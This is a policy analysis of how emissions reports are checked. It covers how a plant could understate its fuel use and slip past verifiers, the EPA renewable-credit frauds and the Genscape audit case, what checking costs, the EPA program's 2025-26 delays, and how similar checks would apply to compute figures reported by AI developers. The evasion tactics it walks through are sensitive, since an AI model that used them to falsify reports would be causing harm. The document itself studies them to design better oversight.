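The gas supplier has such a figure. It billed the plant for about 975 million cubic feet, while the plant reported about 877 million. EPA's program also collects reports from fuel suppliers, and where a supplier lists its deliveries to the individual plant, comparing the two reports would reveal the gap.

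The plant's customers may have another. Suppose the plant sells steam, and its boiler turns 85 percent of the energy in the gas into steam. If an analyst divides the energy in the steam customers bought by the false fuel figure, the boiler appears to be 94 percent efficient, which is remarkably high for an ordinary industrial boiler. The manager could also lower the steam figures in the report, but couldn't change the customers' own bills.

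Tax records are useful because companies have an incentive not to understate their gas purchases in them. Gas is a business expense, so a company that also hid a tenth of its purchases from the tax office would pay more tax.

A site visit helps less against this lie than against a missing boiler, because the inspector sees the right boiler and a working meter but not how much gas the plant burned last year. To find that out, the inspector has to compare the running total on the billing meter with an earlier reading. Two readings a year apart would show the missing 10 percent even if the manager had rewritten every logbook.

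### How a verifier could find the lie, or miss it

An EU verifier traces the fuel figure to its source, so it would ask for the gas bills. Because the manager lowered the figures for all twelve months, any one genuine bill would expose the lie. Spreading the understatement evenly helps it get past the software but makes it easy to find by sampling.

The manager could instead falsify only three months. Cutting the reported fuel by 40 percent in each would also remove about a tenth of the year's total. A verifier who checks three months at random would miss all the false ones 38 percent of the time. But drops that large would stand out when the verifier looked at the monthly trend, so the manager can't easily guard against both tests.

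Forged bills get past both checks. If the verifier works from copies in the manager's files, it is only comparing one of the manager's documents with another. It can detect the forgery by asking the gas supplier directly to confirm the year's total. Whether it does so depends largely on its risk analysis, and a plant with tidy records and no history of trouble may look low-risk.

A manager may be able to underreport emissions without forging anything. Suppose the plant has a second gas connection that supplies a tenth of its fuel, and the manager leaves the account for that connection out of the file. Every bill the verifier sees is genuine and matches the report. To find the second account, the verifier has to notice the pipe during a visit or ask the supplier for a list of all the plant's accounts. But a simple gas-fired plant like this one can go without a visit in some years.

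The manager could also hide fewer tonnes. The hidden 5,306 tonnes are 11 percent of reported emissions, well above the 5 percent materiality threshold, so a verifier should plan enough tests to find an error of that size. If the manager hid 2,500 tonnes, the error would be just below the threshold, and the verifier's sampling plan might not be thorough enough to find it.

Finally, a verifier can find the lie and keep quiet to avoid losing the client. Auditors in Gujarat often falsely reported that the plants paying them had passed. In 2022, China's environment ministry publicly accused four testing and consulting firms of falsifying carbon data or approving it without proper checks.

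### When lying pays

For a company that cares only about money, lying pays when

gain > chance of detection × cost of getting caught

The cost includes any fine, the allowances the company then has to buy, its legal bills and the business it loses.

In the EU, the gain depends on the allowance price. The European Commission publishes a quarterly average of allowance auction prices for its carbon charge on imports (European Commission, *First CBAM certificate price is now available*, 2026). The average for the third quarter of 2026 was €82.32 a tonne (ECOticias, *Transición Ecológica venderá desde febrero de 2027 los certificados de CO2*, 2026). At that price, hiding 5,306 tonnes saves the plant about €437,000 a year. A plant that gets some of its allowances free gains just as much, because it can sell the ones it doesn't surrender.

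The gain from a false report depends on the allowance price. In the first eight months of 2026, the benchmark allowance contract traded between €63.07 and €93.80, according to RiEnergia, so the same false report was worth about €335,000 at the low and €498,000 at the high. Analysts at S&P Global expected prices of €80 to €86 for September to December.

The table shows how large the cost of getting caught must be to cancel a gain of €437,000.

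| Chance of detection | Cost needed to make lying unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 50% | about €870,000 |
| 20% | about €2.2 million |
| 5% | about €8.7 million |
| 1% | about €44 million |

Even the smaller lie of 2,500 tonnes would save about €206,000 a year. A plant that lies every year gains each time but also risks being caught each time. If the chance of detection is 10 percent a year, the plant has about a 35 percent chance of going undetected for ten years.

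Plants in the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program pay nothing for the tonnes they report, so a plant that hides 5,306 tonnes saves no money. Any penalty would outweigh that gain if there were a real chance of detection. Most reporters therefore have little reason to lie, though a plant just above 25,000 tonnes might underreport to drop out of the program, and a company might want to look cleaner to investors or prepare for future limits.

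In a program without payments, few companies have had a reason to try to beat the checks, so there would be about as few known frauds whether the checks were excellent or useless. If a government later charged for each tonne reported through the same system, it could not rely on that record as evidence that the checks work.

### Detection and punishment in Europe

An EU operator that pays the penalty of €100 a tonne must still surrender the missing allowances. For the gas-fired plant, the penalty and allowances together would cost about €967,000 before the inflation adjustment, so a false report would save money on average if the chance of detection was below 45 percent.

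That penalty may not apply to a lie discovered late. In a case about the German sugar producer Nordzucker, a verifier had approved the company's emissions report, and the company had surrendered allowances to match it. The German authority later checked the report and found that it understated emissions, an error the verifier had missed. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the automatic penalty did not cover this situation and that national law should determine the punishment, so the fine for a false report can differ from one country to the next. The ruling didn't depend on whether the company had lied.

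Eight countries in the trading system can imprison offenders who run industrial plants, according to the European Commission. Prison may deter a manager more than a fine would, because the manager would serve the sentence even though the company keeps most of the gain from a false report.

Nobody knows the chance of detection, but the European Commission's figures for 2024 give some idea of how thoroughly authorities check. Of 30 jurisdictions, 18 compared at least some plants' reports with data other than the figures used to allocate free allowances, and 12 did so for every report. Sweden analyzed few reports in detail but cross-checked all of them in this way. Germany is not among the 18, nor is it listed among the countries that inspected sites. Comparisons with other data are the checks most likely to expose a consistent false report, though their effectiveness depends heavily on whether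 the plant itself supplied that data.

Action against verifiers was rare. National accreditation bodies had accredited 94 verifiers for industrial plants. They suspended one in Romania, restricted the range of work of one in Denmark and one in France, and withdrew no accreditations. Authorities and others made 45 complaints about verifiers, 21 of them in Spain. The European Commission does not say what the verifiers did wrong or who noticed, so even the suspension may not have involved fraud.

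Authorities also penalized 31 industrial plants for surrendering too few allowances. An operator that reports its emissions correctly can still incur this penalty by missing the deadline, so the 31 penalties are not a count of false reports.

### Credits for fuel that nobody made

EPA's renewable fuel program is a better test of the agency's checks, because companies can make money there by reporting false figures. The Renewable Fuel Standard requires refiners and importers of gasoline and diesel to replace some petroleum with renewable fuel. A company that makes renewable fuel, such as biodiesel, creates between 1 and 1.7 credits per gallon, depending on the type of fuel, and enters them in an EPA database. Refiners that don't blend enough renewable fuel can buy these credits, which EPA calls Renewable Identification Numbers, or RINs. In 2022 companies traded over 25 billion RINs, worth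 about $38 billion, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Must Improve Controls and Integrate Its Information System* (2023).

A producer here gains by overstating its figures, whereas a plant in a carbon market gains by understating them. The temptation is otherwise much the same, because a company can enter a gallon in the database without making it.

Companies committed a series of frauds between 2011 and 2013, mostly at small biodiesel plants. EPA completed its first enforcement actions in 2013, and by the end of 2021 it had taken 16 actions against 15 companies, 13 of them over fraudulent credits. Thirteen companies had traded nearly 339 million invalid credits and collected about $87 million.

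Many of these false entries could pass the database's tests because they were consistent. When companies trade credits, the buyer and the seller each enter a record, and the software transfers the credits if the records match. A sale of fake credits passes this test because the sale happened and both sides agree on the number, even though the credits don't correspond to any fuel.

Better software would have stopped some of this. As a test, the Inspector General's staff registered a fictional producer with a capacity of zero, and the database accepted 1,000 credits from it. Producers already report their capacity to EPA, but no check compared it with the credits they created. EPA agreed to develop a review process for such cases by early 2024. The same kind of comparison would catch a gas plant that reported a thousand times its true fuel use. A capacity check would stop a producer that had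 no plant or claimed more than its plant could make, but not one whose plant ran at half capacity and claimed to run at 90 percent.

EPA also did not regularly compare the entries with their supporting documents. An official told the EPA Office of Inspector General that the agency lacked the resources to do so. EPA relied mainly on buyers, whom it expects to investigate credits before buying them. A refiner that uses invalid credits must replace them and risks a penalty, as EPA's *Quality Assurance Plans under the Renewable Fuel Standard Program* explains.

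Under this arrangement, a buyer loses money if it accepts a false claim, so it should have more reason to check than a verifier hired by the seller, which may lose money by rejecting one. Even so, 68 companies bought fraudulent credits. They paid about $8.1 million in civil penalties for 164 million credits, or roughly 5 cents each, and also had to replace invalid credits. The Inspector General concluded that these buyers either hadn't checked the credits thoroughly or knew about the fraud and bought them anyway.

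### Adding hired auditors

EPA's *RFS Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Quality Assurance Program* (July 2014) created a voluntary audit program. A producer can have an independent firm check its credits against an EPA-approved plan. EPA says that if audited credits turn out to be invalid, the buyer can, under certain conditions, use the audit as a defense against civil liability. The audits were also meant to help small producers, which had trouble selling their credits after the frauds.

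The program supplemented two existing checks. An engineer had to visit each producer when it registered and every three years after that to confirm that the plant existed and could make the fuel. An outside auditor also reviewed each company's records once a year.

EPA says only about 8 percent of credits go through the voluntary audits. A dishonest producer can usually decline to take part, which limits how much fraud the audits can find. But an auditor's approval makes credits easier to sell, so a dishonest producer that expects a lenient auditor has a reason to join.

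The producer pays the auditor and must agree to the appointment. EPA acknowledged in the 2014 rule that this created a conflict of interest. The rule barred a firm from doing both the voluntary audit and the annual records review for the same producer in the same year. But an auditor could still earn money from the producer for other work, such as the engineering review. EPA allowed this because it didn't want to drive away auditors or raise producers' costs.

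### What Genscape saw and approved

Genscape, an energy data company, said that in February 2014 it became the first auditor to pre-register for the program. Its clients included Gen-X Energy Group and Southern Resources and Commodities, two fuel producers whose managers were committing fraud.

Between March 2013 and March 2014, the two plants generated at least 60 million credits for fuel that they had never made or had only reprocessed. *Genscape's ability to verify RINs under RFS may be revoked* (Kotrba, 2017) attributes this figure to the US Justice Department. The whole scheme ran from October 2012 to April 2015. Gen-X's president and others falsely claimed over 71 million credits and reportedly sold them for $57 million. They also received about $9.5 million in tax refunds.

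Part of the scheme would have been hard to find from documents. Trucks carried finished fuel out of one plant and brought it back, or took it to another, as raw material. The producer then counted it again as new fuel. Because the fuel and the deliveries were real, an auditor could have matched every delivery note to the report without finding a mistake.

Genscape found the fraud anyway during its routine audit work. It noticed a strange pattern of trucks entering and leaving the Southern Resources plant and suspected that fuel was coming back as raw material. EPA said Genscape "essentially uncovered the fraudulent scheme" and documented its findings. In March 2014, Genscape wrote to EPA that it could not rule out that renewable fuel had entered the supply of raw material. In April, it told Gen-X to take corrective steps.

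In September 2014 Genscape approved the credits. EPA later concluded that Genscape had ignored its own evidence, relied on assurances from the president of one of the producers, and failed to complete several of the measures it had requested to stop the fraud. Genscape said that the producers had misled it too, and that it had acted in good faith and had no part in the fraud. The two sides settled before the court decided who was right.

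The case is good evidence that a visit can reveal a lie that software would miss. The process failed after the discovery, when the auditor had to decide whether to reject its client's credits. More thorough audit procedures would not have solved that problem.

EPA's response was slow. In December 2015 it told the two producers that their credits might be invalid, and a month later it notified other companies that had owned or used them. It based the warning on a plea agreement and court documents, so the criminal case had exposed the fraud before EPA's credit program acted. EPA notified Genscape in January 2017 that it intended to bar the firm, almost three years after Genscape's email about the raw material. In May 2019 it revoked Genscape's registration and ordered the firm to replace more than 69 million credits. The 2022 settlement required Genscape to buy and retire 24 million over four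 years, about a third of what EPA had first ordered. Genscape has since left the business.

As of the 2023 audit, this was the only time EPA had revoked an auditor's registration. An auditor weighing a client's fees against the risk of revocation would have seen a penalty that was rare and took years to impose, but was very expensive for the firm that received it.

The producer's motives are also hard to explain by simply comparing gain and penalty. Gen-X's president, who was sentenced to eight years in prison, said he turned to fraud in late 2012 because he feared he would have to close the company. A fine does little to deter a company that already expects to go bankrupt, since it can't lose more than it has. In such cases, prison and the chance of detection matter much more than the size of the fine.

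An EPA enforcement lawyer told the Inspector General that the audit program was ineffective because of doubts about auditors' independence. That is one person's view, and one bad case doesn't show how often auditors approve false credits. In July 2023 EPA told the Inspector General that it had recently tightened its independence rules to reduce conflicts of interest. Restrictions on consulting probably wouldn't have been enough in the Genscape case, though, because the auditor could still have lost the audit fee. If EPA had assigned and paid the auditor, as the researchers did in Gujarat, the same person could have watched the same trucks without risking the loss of a client.

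## What checking costs, who pays, and what happens when public money stops

If EPA had assigned and paid the auditor in the Genscape case, the government would have had to find the money for the auditor's fee, which the fuel producers paid. It could have raised the money by charging the producers, as Gujarat now charges its plants. There are three separate costs: what a company spends on measuring and reporting its own emissions, what an outside examiner charges, and what the agency spends on the program.

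Companies pay for measuring and reporting under both approaches, so that cost is no reason to prefer either one. But it does provide a baseline for judging how large an examiner's fee would be.

### What companies spend on their own reports

In the 2009 rule, EPA estimated that reporting would cost companies $115 million in the first year and $72 million in each later year, in 2006 dollars. *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), the cost statement for EPA's proposal to end most of the program, gives the agency's latest estimate, which is much higher at $303 million a year in 2024 dollars. About $248 million of that pays for some 2.6 million hours of staff time, and the rest goes to equipment, contractors and similar expenses.

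Prices have risen since 2009, and EPA has added industries and tightened the rules for oil and gas. The estimate covers 8,971 reporters, more than the roughly 8,200 that currently report, because it includes companies EPA expected to join under the 2024 rule changes.

The average cost is about $34,000 per reporter, but few companies pay close to that. Oil and gas accounts for $256 million of the total. The table divides EPA's estimates by the number of reporters in each group. The last column shows how much each reporter's costs would rise if it also had to pay $10,000 a year for an outside examination.

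| Source of emissions | Reporters | Hours per reporter | Cost per reporter | Increase from a $10,000 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants using monitors they already have | 1,086 | 5 | $420 | about 2,400% |
| Fuel burning only | 1,813 | 42 | $4,600 | 217% |
| Municipal landfills | 1,131 | 66 | $7,300 | 138% |
| Petrochemical production | 74 | 150 | $14,000 | 71% |
| Fluorinated gas production | 15 | 840 | $67,000 | 15% |
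| Oil and gas systems | 3,000 | 716 | $85,000 | 12% |

The gas-fired plant from the earlier examples belongs in the second row. Its staff spend about a week a year on the report. A $10,000 examiner's fee would more than triple the plant's reporting costs, but it would be negligible for an oil and gas company.

In practice an examiner would charge less for a plant with one boiler and more for a company with hundreds of wells, so the real differences would be smaller. Still, the table helps explain why cost mattered so much to the companies that commented in 2009. Many of them had simple reports to file, and examining a simple report can easily cost more than preparing it.

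### What EPA spends

EPA counts 12 full-time employees on the program. At $67.86 an hour, including benefits and overhead, they cost about $1.7 million a year. EPA's 2021 figure for contractors, database maintenance, guidance and training was $8.4 million, or about $9.4 million in 2024 prices. The total is about $11.1 million, or roughly $1,360 for each of 8,200 reporters.

This is less than 4 percent of what companies spend on their reports. It also covers more than checking, since the agency would need guidance and a database even if it never checked the reports.

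There is one employee for about every 680 reporters. Contractors help, but at that ratio software has to do most of the first review, and staff can look closely at only a small share of the reports. Having so few staff keeps the cost per reporter low, but it also makes site visits rare.

### What an examination costs

In the power-plant programs, EPA spent roughly $60,000 a year on six to eight site audits, or $7,500 to $10,000 each. That figure may leave out some of the time EPA staff spend choosing plants and following up.

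The other fees mentioned earlier are much lower. The reformed system in Gujarat paid auditors 45,000 rupees, about $900, and small aircraft operators paid verifiers an average of about €1,240 in 2011. Wages explain part of the difference, and so does the work, since a small aircraft operator has no boilers or chimneys to inspect.

A site audit also covers less than a verification, because EPA's auditors focus on the monitoring equipment and its records. But a coal-burning power plant with chimney monitors is harder to examine than a plant with one gas meter. The calculations below use $10,000 as a rough stand-in for a verifier's fee, for lack of a better figure.

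The table shows what site audits would cost in a program with 8,200 reporters.

| How often EPA visits | Visits per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sites a year | 100 | $0.75–1 million |
| A random 5 percent each year | 410 | $3.1–4.1 million |
| Every site once in three years | about 2,730 | $20–27 million |
| Every site every year | 8,200 | $62–82 million |

EPA could pay for the first row by raising its spending on the program by less than a tenth. Visiting a random 5 percent each year would take an increase of about a third, and would give a company that falsified its report every year about a 40 percent chance of a visit within ten years. Matching the EU's minimum of one visit every three years would cost about twice what EPA now spends on the program.

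### Fixed costs and costs per reporter

Under either approach, the total cost of checking has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of reporters:

total cost = fixed cost + (cost per reporter × number of reporters)

Agency checking has a large fixed cost for software, written checks and core staff, but each additional report costs little because the same software can test it. The fixed cost of third-party verification is for accrediting and supervising the verifiers. The program must also pay a verifier's fee for every plant, and that fee is most of the cost per reporter.

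EPA's statement allows a rough estimate of the agency's fixed and per-reporter costs. Under the proposal, nearly all reporters would leave the program, and the oil and gas companies would stop reporting until 2034. EPA expects this to save it five employees and $4.6 million a year, leaving seven employees and about $6.5 million. If we treat the $6.5 million as fixed and divide the $4.6 million among 8,200 reporters, each reporter costs the agency about $565 a year.

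This is an approximation. EPA assumed its other spending would fall in proportion to its staff. Also, the seven remaining employees may be there because oil and gas reports are unusually complicated, in which case part of their cost would be variable.

For third-party verification, suppose that supervision takes ten government employees at EPA's rates plus $600,000 in other spending, about $2 million in all, and that each verification costs $10,000. The two approaches then compare as follows:

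| Number of reporters | Agency checking | Third-party verification |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $6.5 million | $2.1 million |
| 800 (about the size of California's program) | $7.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 8,200 | $11.1 million | $84.0 million |

On these assumptions, agency checking and third-party verification cost the same at about 480 reporters. Above that number, agency checking is cheaper, and at 8,200 reporters verification costs more than seven times as much. If verifiers charged only $3,000, the costs would be equal at about 1,850 reporters, and verification would still cost more than twice as much in a program the size of EPA's.

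The calculation also favors verification, because it assumes verifiers would replace EPA's own checks. EPA said in 2009 that it would test the data for consistency in any case. If EPA kept its present system and also required verifiers, the total cost would be about $95 million.

EPA's cost argument holds up well for the program it was designing, but it does not apply to a program with very few reporters. The first row of the table exaggerates how badly agency checking would do there, because no sensible government would spend $6.5 million on software and staff to check 12 reports. It could hire two analysts at about $141,000 each, give them ordinary spreadsheets, and pay $10,000 for a visit to each reporter, for a total of about $400,000.

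Third-party verification could also run on a smaller scale. One official might supervise the verifiers, and 12 fees would add $120,000, for a total of about $260,000. That is one salary less than agency checking, so the difference would disappear if supervision took two officials.

With only 12 reporters, cost is a poor reason to prefer either approach. Even if the examinations were ten times as expensive, the total would be $1.2 million a year, whoever hired the examiners. The agency could also visit every reporter every year, which would avoid the main weakness of agency checking in programs with thousands of sites.

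Verification firms might have more trouble with so few clients. At $10,000 each, 12 verifications a year bring in $120,000, which would hardly support one small specialist firm, let alone several competitors. The firms would have to charge more or earn most of their income elsewhere, perhaps by advising the same companies.

### Who bears the cost

The approach that costs least overall can cost the government more. In the example with 8,200 reporters, agency checking costs taxpayers $11.1 million and companies almost nothing beyond the time spent answering questions. Verification costs taxpayers $2 million and companies $82 million. A finance ministry looking only at its own budget would choose verification, even though it costs far more in total.

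Companies can pass some of the cost of checking on to their customers, more easily if their competitors pay it too. A cement maker whose rivals all need verifiers can raise its prices more safely than one that competes with imports from a country that doesn't require verification.

Whether an examination is worth its price depends on what the report is used for. In the EU, the gas-fired plant would need allowances worth about €4.4 million a year at the average price for the third quarter of 2026. A verifier's fee of around €10,000 would be about 0.2 percent of that, and finding a 1 percent error would recover more than four times the fee. In the US program, the same examination improves the data, but no payment depends on the data, so the examination is harder to justify for every plant.

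The cost per tonne also depends on the plant's size. A $10,000 fee is about 19 cents per tonne for the gas-fired plant, but $2 per tonne for a plant that emits 5,000 tonnes. This supports exemptions for small emitters, like the one the EU gives aircraft operators, as long as someone else holds the necessary data.

### A program EPA may end

On September 16, 2025, EPA proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 of the program's 47 source categories, beginning with emissions from 2025. In the remaining category, oil and gas, local gas distributors would also leave the program, and the other companies would next have to report their emissions from 2034.

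EPA argued that it did not need the data. It has used them to help write standards for a few kinds of sources, such as landfills and oil and gas facilities, but has no plans to regulate most of the industries that report. If it needs figures for a particular rule, it can request them from the companies the rule would cover. EPA also pointed out that companies could keep collecting data for themselves.

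Targeted requests would cost companies less than annual reports, but they would give EPA much less to check against. If a company reported only once, EPA would have no earlier report to compare it with. EPA would also lose much of its knowledge of what a normal plant looks like.

The think tank C2ES (2025) objected that EPA had almost certainly overstated the $303 million saving, because many companies would still have to report to states or other federal agencies, meet requirements in export markets, or pay for third-party verification. It added that oil and gas companies would have to rebuild their reporting systems for 2034. These objections are reasonable, since a company saves little on its fuel meters and records if it needs them for another report. If C2ES is right about verification, ending the public program would push some companies to hire the private examiners that EPA decided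 against in 2009.

EPA received more than 50,000 comments. According to the National Law Review, some businesses asked the agency to keep all or part of the program. Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, urged EPA to withdraw the proposal, citing investment in carbon capture and the competitiveness of US energy exports.

EPA postponed the next round of reports while it considered the comments. Companies were originally required to report their 2025 emissions by March 31, 2026. EPA had proposed moving the deadline to June 10, but in February it chose October 30 instead. In the Federal Register notice *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), EPA said it expected to finish the main rule by July and that the delay would give it time to prepare its reporting software, if needed.

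Environmental groups sued EPA on April 23 over its latest delay to greenhouse gas reporting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay* (2026). Environmental Defense Fund's *Green Groups Challenge Trump EPA's Efforts to Delay the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2026) reports that six organizations also asked EPA that day to reconsider the delay. EPA asked the court to pause the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database, and an association of domestic energy producers asked to join it on EPA's side.

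EPA had not issued a final rule by the end of July. On October 8, it moved the deadline again, to March 10, 2027. This time it did not invite comments beforehand, but it promised a 45-day comment period afterwards. The National Law Review reports that EPA said it needed more time for the comments on the proposal and could not get e-GGRT ready for the October deadline. On October 22, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Environmental Integrity Project sued over the new delay. By early December, EPA had still not decided whether to end the program.

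EPA has also lost nearly a quarter of its staff since January 2025 and has reorganized the office that runs the program. According to the National Law Review, these changes may be slowing the decision. They may also help explain the software problem, but the staff figure covers the whole agency. Another possible explanation is that EPA gave little priority to software for reports it hoped to abolish.

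### What the delays do to the checks

EPA's software can't check reports until companies can submit them. The agency usually publishes the data seven to eight months after the deadline, so if it keeps to that schedule, the public will see the 2025 figures in October or November 2027, about a year late.

Reports on 2026 emissions are still due March 31, 2027, only three weeks after reports on 2025 emissions. EPA would then have to review two years of reports at once. Normally it has months to get errors corrected before the next year's reports arrive. Its year-to-year checks would compare 2026 reports with 2025 reports that it had barely begun to examine. If a plant had made the same mistake in both years, the figures would look consistent, and only a comparison with 2024 would reveal the change.

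EPA has also fallen behind on the national greenhouse gas inventory, the country's annual account of its total emissions. Lyon (2026) reports in *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas* that EPA failed to release it two years in a row and that the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability produced one instead. Lyon writes for the Environmental Defense Fund, which is suing EPA over the delays.

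Researchers can therefore take over some of the government's work when the government stops doing it. They can compile and analyze existing data, but a university has no power to make a cement plant report its fuel use or explain a strange figure. If companies stop reporting, researchers will have less data to work with.

### How the states responded

At least nine state programs rely in some way on the federal reporting rule, according to the National Law Review. How much a repeal would affect them depends largely on how they refer to the rule. California's regulation adopts federal provisions as they stood on specified dates, so the state's methods would stay in place after a federal repeal. Colorado, New York, Oregon and Washington have similar protection.

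New Jersey's rules for gas utilities refer to the federal measurement methods without naming a version, so the rules could become obsolete if EPA deletes those methods. Maryland, Massachusetts and Minnesota face similar risks.

Fixing the date means California has to amend its own regulation before it can adopt a better way to measure emissions or correct a mistake in an old emission factor. This is a small burden for a state with an experienced air agency, but it could be a serious one for a state that relied on EPA because it lacked the staff to write its own methods.

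Colorado's legal requirements were safe, but companies had been using EPA's software to submit their state reports. When the software was out of date, the state first agreed to accept reports after its March deadline. Later, instead of also postponing its October 2 deadline, it created its own workbooks and reporting form, according to the National Law Review.

Colorado kept its reports coming with a workbook, which a state can write in far less time than it takes to build a national reporting system. But a company that fills in a workbook does not get e-GGRT's warnings and stop signs. Colorado would have to build similar tests into the workbook or run them afterwards, and it could compare a plant only with others in Colorado.

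Separate state programs also produce figures that are harder to compare. New York converts methane to CO2 equivalent using its warming effect over 20 years, while California and the federal program use 100 years, so a tonne of methane counts for roughly three times as much in a New York report. An analyst would have to convert the figures before comparing plants in the two states.

### Whether verifiers would have kept going

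Hired verifiers would avoid some of the problems these events caused. Companies pay them, so a cut in EPA's budget would not stop their work, and they can read meters and fuel bills even when e-GGRT is not running. But companies hire them mainly because the law requires it, so their work still depends largely on that requirement staying in place. The table compares how the two approaches would cope with problems like those of 2025 and 2026.

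| What happens | Agency checking | Third-party verification |
|---|---|---|
| The agency loses a quarter of its staff | The software still runs, but staff follow up fewer flags | Verifiers still examine reports, but fewer officials supervise them |
| The reporting software isn't ready | Reports and checks both wait | Verifiers can examine the company's records, and the company can submit the report another way if the rules allow |
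| The government postpones the deadline | The checks wait | Companies can postpone the verification |
| The government ends the program | Checking stops | Most verification stops, except where customers, investors or another government want it |

Verifiers have a clear advantage in the first two rows and none in the third. In the last row, they continue only where someone else wants their opinion. New York requires verification, but it also shows the limits of the verifiers' advantage. The state has announced that it will not enforce its first reporting deadline, June 1, 2027, until the end of that year, because it plans to amend the rule. Of the two lawsuits challenging the program, a court dismissed one, and the parties to the other have agreed to pause it until April 2027.

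Verification can also strengthen the case for repealing a program. EPA's proposal would save companies $303 million a year and the agency only $4.6 million. If all 8,200 reporters had also been paying $10,000 each for a verifier, supporters of repeal could have claimed another $82 million in savings. Verification firms might lobby to keep the program because they would lose that income, but their clients would be glad to drop the requirement.

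A government could protect agency checking from budget cuts by charging reporters a fee, if the law let the agency spend the money without yearly approval from the legislature. A fee of about $1,360 per reporter would cover everything EPA now spends on the program, and it would be far less than the assumed price of a verification. But a fee would not have settled the dispute over the US program, because EPA's own costs are a small part of the savings it expects from repeal.

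Verifiers depend on public bodies even when nobody wants to end the program. A public body has to decide how a plant should calculate its emissions, because otherwise the verifier has no standard to check against. An official also has to act when the verifier refuses to approve a report. If the authority lacks the staff to set the emissions figure itself, a company can fail verification without facing any consequences.

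Accreditation would lapse more slowly. If the public body stopped processing applications, verifiers could keep working until their current accreditation expired, up to five years later in the EU and three in California. Nobody would oversee their work in the meantime, so they would have less reason to risk displeasing a client. An EU country could use another member state's accreditation body, but California would have to find or create a substitute for its air agency.

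## What automatic checks could find with about a dozen AI developers

EPA wrote its electronic checks for about 8,000 facilities. An agency overseeing about a dozen AI developers would hardly need software to sort their reports, since an analyst could read them all in a few days. But a dozen reports would give the analyst little to compare each figure with, so statistical and year-to-year checks would lose most of their value. Range and algorithm checks work as well for one developer as for thousands of plants, but they miss false reports that are consistent, so the agency would depend heavily on outside data.

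### Comparing developers with one another

A common statistical rule flags any figure more than three standard deviations from the average. With ten reports, this rule can never raise a flag, however wrong a figure is. Among n values, none can lie farther from the mean than

(n − 1) / √n sample standard deviations

For n = 10, that is 9 / 3.16, or 2.85.

The limit exists because an extreme figure also raises the standard deviation. Suppose nine developers each report 10^26 FLOP, and a tenth makes a unit error and reports 10^29. The mean rises to about 10^28 and the standard deviation to about 3.2 × 10^28, so the tenth figure is 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. It would still be about 2.85 standard deviations above the mean if it were a million times larger.

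With 12 reports the limit is 3.18, so the rule can work in principle. But it would flag a figure only if that figure were at least about 9.5 standard deviations from the average of the other 11, with the standard deviation also calculated from those 11. With 100 cement plants the limit is 9.9, which is high enough not to matter.

The agency can get around the limit by comparing each developer only with the others. Any analyst would then notice the figure of 10^29. But honest developers differ widely. Suppose nine reports typically differ from their average by a factor of three, and honest figures follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The tenth figure would have to be about 14 times the average, or a fourteenth of it, to fall outside the range that should contain 95 percent of honest reports. A developer that left out a quarter of its training compute would change its figure by far less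 than that.

### Comparing this year with last year

A cement plant usually runs the same kiln for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months. Anthropic released at least five Claude models between April and November 2026, including those that 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists with their test results. A yearly report would compare the latest model with one several generations older.

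The amount of computation doesn't always rise, either. Each of OpenAI's early GPT models was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But GPT-5 used less computation than its predecessor for pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A year-to-year check would have flagged this drop, although outside analysts think it was real.

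Training methods change even faster. After pretraining, developers now train models to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that compute for this stage grew about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four to five times a year. The first rate is equivalent to roughly 250-fold to 10,000-fold a year. No developer can sustain that for long, but while it lasted, the previous year's figure would have been almost useless to an agency.

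Automatic checks can't detect a moderate lie among changes this large. If a developer's training compute really grew 4.5 times in a year and it hid a quarter of the new total, its report would show growth of 3.4 times, and both figures look ordinary. The agency could get more comparisons by asking for a report on each model soon after training instead of once a year, but two models trained a few months apart can still differ greatly for good reasons.

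### Checking the arithmetic of a training run

The range and algorithm checks depend on physical limits and known formulas, so the number of reporters doesn't matter. They are also fairly simple for a language model to run.

A language model learns from text that the developer has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives

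training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. In some designs, they are only a fraction of the total. If the model processes the same text twice, the tokens in that text count twice.

Suppose a developer reports a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters and 3 × 10^13 tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The developer also reports using 50,000 chips that can each perform up to 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In large training runs, they typically reach 30 to 50 percent of their top speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes how the research group compiles its public database of models. At 40 percent utilization, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also assumes, the 50,000 chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second,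 and the training run takes 4.5 million seconds, or 52 days.

The agency can also estimate electricity use. Epoch AI starts with the chip's rated 700 watts, then multiplies by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.08 to include cooling and other building needs. This gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or 70 megawatts for all 50,000. Over 52 days, the total is about 87.5 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

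If the developer reports all these figures, the agency can catch several honest mistakes by dividing the reported compute by what the chips could have done at top speed in 52 days:

- The developer counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, although the usual convention is two. It reports 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilization of 20 percent. That is low enough to justify a question.
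- The developer uses the model's total parameters instead of the active ones. If the total is ten times higher, the report shows 9 × 10^26 FLOP and implies a utilization of 400 percent, which is impossible.

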